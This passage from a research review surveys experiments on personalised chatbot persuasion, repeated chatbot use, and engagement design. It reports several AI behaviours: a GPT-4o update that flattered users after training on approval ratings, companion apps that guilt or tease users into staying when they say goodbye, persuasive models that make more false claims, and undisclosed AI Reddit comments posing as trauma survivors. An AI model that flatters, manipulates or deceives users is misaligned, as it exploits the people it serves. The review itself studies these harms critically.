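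None of these studies measured whether the combined record influences people more than chats or viewing data alone, and it isn't clear that anyone outside the companies has tried. Garimella proposes giving a chatbot different invented memories, asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. This would show how personal data changes what the chatbot writes, but not how the answers affect readers. To measure influence, researchers could randomly assign people to systems that use their chats, their viewing data, both or neither, all with the same objective. If combining the records increases influence, people whose system used both should change their opinions or purchases more than any other group.

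## What experiments show about personal data and chatbot persuasion

In most experiments on personalised persuasion, researchers give a language model a few facts about each person and have it try to change that person's mind. How persuasive the model is and how much the personal data adds are separate questions. Suppose a plain chatbot shifts opinions by 9 points on a 100-point scale, and one with personal data shifts them by 9.5. Comparing the second chatbot with no conversation would show a large effect of personalised AI, even though the data contributed only half a point.

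### How persuasive chatbots are

Current chatbots are very persuasive in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain how much they agreed with a policy, had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and then asked again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

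The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, which suggests that tailoring explains little of the advantage.

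*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans were equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 estimates came from versions of GPT-3, and seven of the 12 came from single written messages instead of conversations. Results varied a lot between studies. Only one estimate involved personalisation, so the average gives almost no information about how much personal data adds to persuasion.

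### Two studies that found a gain

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for particular kinds of people, using instructions about a sentence long. One instruction was for an iPhone advert aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another was for a climate speech aimed at people who value loyalty. Participants rated the messages and filled in questionnaires about their personality or values.

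Extraverts tended to prefer the advert for extraverts, and people who valued fairness tended to prefer the speech about fairness. Agreeable people showed no particular preference for the adverts written for them. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no measurable difference.

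However, the first three studies mostly compared messages that suited a person with messages that suited someone else. This doesn't show whether a personalised message works better than a generic one, because a quiet person may simply dislike an advert about parties. Only the fourth study included generic adverts. ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, tailored to the most pronounced personality trait of each of 297 people. People who saw the personalised Rome advert first gave ratings 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than people who saw the generic one first, and said they would pay $117 more. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both adverts, the price difference fell to $58. The personalised sneaker adverts showed no significant gain, and nobody in the study bought anything.

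*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of personal data on persuasion in live debates. Each of 900 Americans spent ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

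The best-known result is that GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%), compared with human opponents who didn't have them. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of supplying the data.

The 81.2% figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who debated a human reached a certain level of agreement, the odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. The researchers also reported that when personalised GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

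The effect of the personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was also significant. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced that claim after finding a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all. Human opponents gained no measurable advantage from the same six facts, though they had little time to use them.

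### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personal data adds to chatbot persuasion. Across three studies, 76,977 people in Britain took part in experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade participants in conversations averaging nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

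The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways:

- In the first, they added the person's starting opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they trained models further on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal information. Besides the opinion and reasons, this covered nine items, among them age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
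- In the third, a separate model used the same information to predict which of 12 to 20 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The effect is probably real, but it was only about a twentieth of the 9.4-point shift that the average conversation produced.

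Other changes had larger effects. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Choosing replies by their predicted effect, with or without personal data, added 2.3 points for open models and made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the developer's later training were 3.5 points apart.

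These gains came with lower accuracy. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of settings, conversations contained about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the gains, though. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Apparently, a model that has to make many claims simply gets more of them wrong.

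The 0.43 points don't necessarily capture the total value of knowing someone, because the experiments measured only what a model gains from having some facts in advance. People also tell a chatbot about themselves during a conversation. If Denise writes that she is worried about interest payments, a chatbot can respond to that worry without a profile.

### Adverts, donations and investments

Tailoring may work better for selling things than for politics, where many people have heard the arguments before. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between adverts by a language model and by human experts, both written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The two did about equally well, with 51.1% preferring the model's adverts. In a second study with 800 people, the adverts instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority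 or to what most people choose, and 59.1% preferred the model's. The studies show that a model can do this work as well as an expert, and much more cheaply. Neither study compared personalised adverts with generic ones, so they do not show that using personality data made the adverts more persuasive.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has a similar limit, because it measured how persuasive people thought adverts were, not whether the adverts persuaded them. People rated real political adverts from Facebook as more persuasive when the wording suited their own level of openness.

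In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested personalised appeals using donations of real money. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among them. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a very different person. Personalised appeals did better than generic ones in one of the two experiments. In the other, they did not, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse. Personalising could therefore make a company less persuasive if its guesses about its users are wrong, as those of Zaman and Garimella's model often were.

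The largest gain in persuasion from using personal data comes from an experiment on investment advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical companies' shares, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose shares with similar prospects and assigned the AI's recommended ranking in advance. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to fit their demographic details and values, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. Of these participants, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

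People in the tailored group said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, correct or likeable. A company that monitored only its users' ratings would have missed the change in their decisions. People who knew less about investing seemed easier to sway, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis as a main test. Judging from the figures, the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 36 points, and even the low end is far above anything in the political experiments.

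Denise's choice of a loan is more like choosing shares than deciding about immigration, because she has no settled view and several offers may look equally good to her. But tailoring doesn't always work in such cases. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) put 407 people in a fictional situation they knew nothing about, where an AI assistant argued against expert advice. Framing the argument around the person's interests and background made the AI less persuasive, and so did a warm tone. With both, the AI was more persuasive than the separate effects would suggest. People tended to side with the AI over the expert even without personalisation.

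### Signals from the body

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested data that people give off without meaning to, unlike survey answers, which they choose to give. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each reply and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Participants learned about this only halfway through the experiment.

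Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with the measurements and 26% of those without.

These differences are large but come from very few people, and the measurements may not explain them. The chatbot without the data also lacked the instruction to infer people's states and choose a tone. With the data and the instruction, it asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, which might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving a third version the same instructions with another person's heart rate. They also didn't test whether the chatbot's guesses about people's feelings were correct.

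After participants learned about the measurements, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions changed. Because everyone found out at the same point in the session, tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

### Why the results differ

This table includes only experiments that compared a personalised version with an unpersonalised one:

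| Study | Personal data | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, fourth study | One personality trait | Rome advert rated 0.43 higher out of 7; no significant gain for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six survey facts | Odds of greater agreement 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion and reasons, in some versions nine more items | Opinions moved 0.43 points further out of 100 |
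| Caffier and colleagues | Four survey facts | Gain in one experiment of two |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic details and values | 59.2% reconsidered, up from 35.0% |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Rated 1.42 higher out of 7 |

The results disagree less than they appear to. A standard formula converts Salvi's 48.7% into about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If people's answers in the 2025 political experiments had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a guess, then 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, which is inside Salvi's interval. Salvi's debates involved too few people to distinguish a moderate gain from a tiny one.

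The effect of tailoring also depends on how strong the untailored message is. Tailoring has more room to improve a generic advert for Rome than a chatbot that already produces a stream of relevant facts. A tailored message can still fail to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts about ten political issues. Texts that GPT-4 had adapted to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. Nobody read an unadapted GPT-4 text, so the study can't show whether the profiles helped or hurt.

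Those participants read texts and couldn't reply. In the 2025 political experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The evidence doesn't clearly show that personal data helps more with written messages, even though these can be adapted only with data collected beforehand. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political messages written from people's profiles did no better than untargeted ones.

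The kind of personal data may matter more than the amount. Someone's age and party are of little use in predicting how they will weigh a school-uniform policy, but their values are directly relevant to whether they prefer a safe investment to a risky one.

Most of these studies measured opinions, ratings or intentions, which may not predict what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. Of the chatbot versions tested, the one based on supplying information changed opinions most but raised signing least, though still by 16.2 points.

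The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. A small effect of personal data on opinions therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect on actions. Personal data might be more useful for finding people who already agree but haven't acted than for changing anyone's mind, but this experiment didn't test personal data.

Most of the studies measured people's responses straight away. In the 2025 political experiments, some participants were contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the shift remained. It is unknown whether the part due to personal data fades at the same rate.

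### Tests on people's own histories

The chatbots in these experiments had a few survey answers, not years of chats and viewing. Even Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial used only a questionnaire or the previous days' conversations. The field experiments on feeds didn't measure the effect of personal data separately. Two projects used longer histories, both from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

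Researchers from the University of Zurich ran one of these experiments on AI persuasion without telling the forum's users or moderators, which they should not have done. The moderators revealed it in April 2025. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model was first used to infer the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

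The people in this experiment hadn't agreed to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Some replied sincerely to AI comments that described invented traumas. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify the deception and that they had checked each comment for harm. But a reviewer can't know how a particular stranger will react to a comment, and other researchers had studied the same question with volunteers. After the moderators complained, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

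In a draft summary, the team reported that posters credited 18% of the personalised replies with changing their view, compared with 17% of generic AI replies and about 3% of ordinary users' comments. If these figures are right, guessing people's traits added about one percentage point. The comparison with ordinary users is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. The invented life stories may also have helped change people's views. The study is unpublished, so outsiders can't check much of this.

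Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used old posts from the forum and didn't contact anyone. They trained a system to search each person's earlier Reddit activity, which averaged 784 posts and comments, for material that might be relevant to the argument. A language model then predicted which replies had changed the person's mind. One large model's F1 score, the measure Zaman and Garimella used, rose from 0.33 without the history to 0.47 with it. A smaller commercial model's score rose only from 0.25 to 0.28.

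With general-purpose summaries of the same histories, that smaller model did much worse, scoring about 0.1. So more data doesn't automatically help. In these tests, the useful details depended on the topic and on the model making the prediction. A note that Denise distrusts banks might help predict her response to an argument about loans, but make the prediction less accurate for an argument about schools.

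Predicting which existing reply will work is also easier than writing a better one. Still, a company with years of someone's chats could search them this way before each answer. None of the persuasion experiments gave a chatbot that much material or any viewing data, so their small estimates apply to small profiles.

### Multiplying a small effect by many users

It is easy to get the arithmetic wrong when scaling up a small effect. Commentators often argue that even a tiny effect matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and Matz and colleagues similarly extrapolate from their results to the hundreds of adverts people see every day.

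The 0.43 points from the political experiments are an average movement on an agreement scale, so they can't be used to calculate how many people changed their minds because of personal data. For a chatbot with 100 million users, the result doesn't imply 430,000 changed minds. It could mean that everyone moved by less than half a point and nobody changed sides.

Suppose, generously, that each point did produce one new supporter per hundred people. The total would still depend on how many people had the conversation and how long the effect lasted:

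| Assumption | New supporters due to personal data |
|---|---|
| All 100 million users discuss the issue with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them | 430,000 |
| Only 2% of them do | 8,600 |
| Only 2% do, and 40% of the effect lasts a month | 3,440 |

If a rival campaign used the same method, the net effect could be close to zero. The tenth advert for Rome also probably has less effect than the first, so the effects of hundreds of adverts can't simply be added up.

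Averages can also hide harm. If tailoring had no effect on most people but a strong effect on a few who were frightened, lonely or short of money, the average effect in a large experiment could still be less than half a point. Someone in Denise's position might be one of them. To test this, researchers would have to identify such people in advance and study enough of them, which raises ethical problems.

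The same calculation suggests that personal data might matter more in getting people to talk to a chatbot than in the conversation itself. At 9.4 points per conversation, 2 million conversations would produce 188,000 new supporters. Persuading another 2 million people to start talking would add 188,000 more, about 22 times as many as the personal data adds in the second row of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle to using AI this way. A feed that uses personal data to predict what each user will stop for could help a company or campaign overcome that obstacle, which these experiments avoided by paying people to talk.

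## How repeated chatbot use changes behaviour

Most persuasion experiments end after one conversation, so they can't show whether someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening comes to trust it more, tell it more or get tired of it. Several trials have followed people for days or weeks to find out, and some also varied whether the chatbot had personal data.

### Five days of relationship advice

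In the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, a description of the user based on a questionnaire, or neither. The 992 participants talked with the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Daily topics included what they valued in a healthy relationship and setting boundaries with someone in their life.

People in the memory and questionnaire groups noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of the results. The table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations, with an asterisk for statistically significant ones.

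| Measure | Change with each session | Memory group, compared with no personalisation, after day one | Questionnaire group, compared with no personalisation, after day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19* | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| How deep and intimate the conversation felt | +0.12* | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| How competent the chatbot seemed | +0.15* | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Readiness to take its advice | +0.08* | −0.35* | −0.41* |

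These figures look somewhat larger than they would in ordinary standard deviations, because the researchers excluded lasting differences between people when calculating the spread. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to one from other changes over the five days, such as participants getting used to the questions.

Both personalised groups were less ready to take advice after the first conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that this chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its answers may have caused the difference. In the questionnaire group, the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

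Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The researchers counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, and the count rose faster in the memory group. Over the five days it averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, remembering personal data helps a chatbot collect more of it. People in the memory group didn't rate their conversations as more intimate, so they may have been revealing more than they realised.

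Only one difference between groups in the preregistered outcomes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. After the trial, people in the questionnaire group were 0.29 SD more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people without personalisation. In the other two groups, comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts had fallen. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, which makes it a less natural substitute for a person.

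On the last day, participants also did a task designed to detect over-reliance. They proposed new uses for a household object with the help of an AI, which made some impossible suggestions. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, although everyone got the full amount. The personalised groups accepted barely more impossible suggestions than the others (0.05 SD for memory and 0.07 for the questionnaire), and a difference much above 0.2 SD is unlikely. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but accepting good suggestions isn't over-reliance. The task is also very different from deciding whether to leave a partner or take out a loan, so the results may not apply to such decisions.

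The chatbots in this trial used only what people had stated, and the researchers instructed the chatbots not to speculate beyond that. Akbulut and colleagues note that richer data, such as browsing history, might have different effects. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a chatbot that also had someone's viewing data.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study that varied how friendly the chatbot was. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, confiding and claiming to have feelings. They added or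 subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people liked the colder versions more than they had at first. They didn't find the warmer versions any more helpful than the colder ones.

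To measure attachment, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their answers averaged 6 points higher with the warmer versions and rose over the month, even though they felt less and less understood. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may not reflect a steadily growing bond. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

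The researchers looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, and calculated that there would be one extra case for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. That implies rates of about 25% with the warmer version and 21% with the colder one, so most of these people would probably have shown the pattern with a colder chatbot too. Some may have shown it only because their ratings varied by chance.

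Using a warm chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social contact (0.04 SD, interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

Memory had very little effect in this trial either. It didn't change how much people liked the chatbot or how they felt after a month. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, and AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. People could tell whether their chatbot had a memory, but a warm manner also made chatbots seem more personalised. Among chatbots without memory, the warmer versions were rated 13 points higher on personalisation than the colder ones. People may be poor judges of how much data a friendly chatbot has about them.

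People liked a moderately warm version of the chatbot best and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about 1 point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the version that produced the most attachment.

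### Whether people follow the advice

People can feel close to a chatbot without following its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes, and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

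Among people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies. People followed serious advice nearly as readily as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Half of the people who discussed a problem used a chatbot that had their demographic details and their answers to questions about the problem and their well-being. Of these people, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The interval for this difference of about 4 points runs from about 0.2 to 8, so the true effect of giving the chatbot the data could be tiny or fairly large. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may have a record of hundreds of conversations.

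These figures are self-reported. Some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had, or may have counted something they would have done anyway. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with real money, in which participants talked to an AI or a person about how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how they divided the money. The AI was instructed to discuss the decision, not to argue for giving, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment in which AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers.

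The advice in Luettgau's trial had no lasting benefit or harm on average. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A filter removed harmful advice before anyone saw it. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

None of these trials covered money problems like Denise's. Anthropic found that 11% of the conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance were about personal finance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Some of those people wanted help with credit-card debt.

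### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people sent a chatbot more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

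However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this difference does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. Suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and that 30 out of 100 lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10 out of 100 others. Then 75% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 44% of light users.

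Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so random assignment doesn't show whether heavier use makes people lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't fully solve this problem, because something that happens later, such as a marriage breaking down in the second week, may make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot. Loneliness and chatbot use could also increase each other, if lonely people turn to a chatbot and then see less of their friends.

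### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

Researchers decided how the chatbot behaved in these trials, but in ordinary use companies keep adjusting their chatbots, partly in response to users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong at the company in April 2025.

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

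The problem resembles one that arose when researchers trained models on the approval of simulated users, but this one reached the public. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because people may like sycophantic answers.

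By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kirk's results support that explanation, since ratings from a first conversation overstated how engaging people would find a warm chatbot a few weeks later. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures on how many people acted differently because of the update.

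OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, and to try some updates on volunteers first. An outside critique, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, objects that the company didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

Later evidence suggests the wider problem has continued. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a *Science* study led by Myra Cheng, which found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that agreeable answers make people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts. Reducing flattery may also make a chatbot less appealing. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from Reddit users and language models, and GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except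 sycophancy. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so flattery may not explain the result.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most make money from subscriptions, extra purchases or adverts, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

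In one study, GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short chats on six popular apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. Many of the replies used tactics to keep the user chatting, such as expressing hurt, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye. These tactics appeared in 59% of replies to the goodbye on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They appeared in none on Flourish, an app designed for well-being.

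The researchers' reported average of 37% covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's summary calls the farewells "real", although software played the users. Real users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in the three sets the researchers checked.

The audit can't show whether the companies intended any of this. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and someone may have written a possessive one on purpose. A model could also have learned clingy behaviour from fiction, or from training that rewarded long conversations.

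De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen type of reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
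|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Hinting that there was more to say worked best, and it didn't make people more likely to want to quit the app. The reported rise in engagement of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. People stayed after the hint because they were curious, and some replied to the other messages because they were angry, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any tactic. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

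This comes closer to most definitions of manipulation than an ordinary ranked feed, because the reply is an attempt to change what someone wants just after they have said it. But the experiment measured at most a few extra minutes and didn't check whether people came back the next day. The replies also used no personal data. If Denise said goodnight to a chatbot that remembered her debts, it could hint that it had thought of a way to tell her husband about them. That might keep her talking longer than a vague promise would, but the experiment didn't test it.

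### Novelty and paid participants

In the DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, while in Kirk's trial they felt less understood each week. People may warm to a chatbot during the first week and then tire of it. Kirk and colleagues could have missed the early warming because they asked about this only once a week, first after about five conversations, the length of the whole DeepMind trial. Fading novelty can't be the full explanation, though, because people in Kirk's trial found the colder chatbots more engaging over time.

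Payment could distort the results in either direction. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, with a $4 bonus for finishing, and only about 10% of those who began the sessions dropped out. Ordinary users who dislike a chatbot stop using it, so those who remain are probably more attached to it than the average paid participant. The trials also limited how long people talked. In Kirk's, participants couldn't talk to the chatbot for half the night, as a lonely or frightened person might at home. Differences between randomly assigned groups are still real effects under trial conditions, but they may be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

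The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. In Luettgau's trial, roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group, including those who had talked about hobbies, developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the usual screening threshold within two to three weeks. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will therefore get worse soon after talking to a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot contributed. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 2,302 people would contain about two such cases, and researchers could not tell them apart from people who got worse for other reasons.

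## What internal documents, courts and regulators show

Companies can run much larger experiments on their users than outside researchers can, but they seldom publish the results. Leaks, lawsuits and official investigations sometimes reveal them, along with memos in which staff argued about them. These records are good evidence of what a company knew and decided, but weaker evidence of how a feed affected people. A whistleblower or one side in a lawsuit usually selected them, and outsiders can't tell how typical they are.

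### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN, writes that in December the company decided to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018. Zuckerberg said publicly that the change would strengthen ties between friends and that people might spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), cites internal memos and training videos in which staff gave another reason, which was to stop the fall in engagement.

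Facebook gave each interaction a number of points and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

In 2017, Facebook began giving each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as many points as a like, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The points also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

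Suppose the friend's kitchen photograph and the angry post about landlords had appeared on Facebook in 2018. With 40 likes and 2 significant comments, the photograph would score 40 + 60 = 100 points, before any adjustment for who knew whom. With 10 likes, 12 angry faces and 8 significant comments, the angry post would score 10 + 60 + 240 = 310. It would still score 250 without the angry faces, because most of its points come from the comments.

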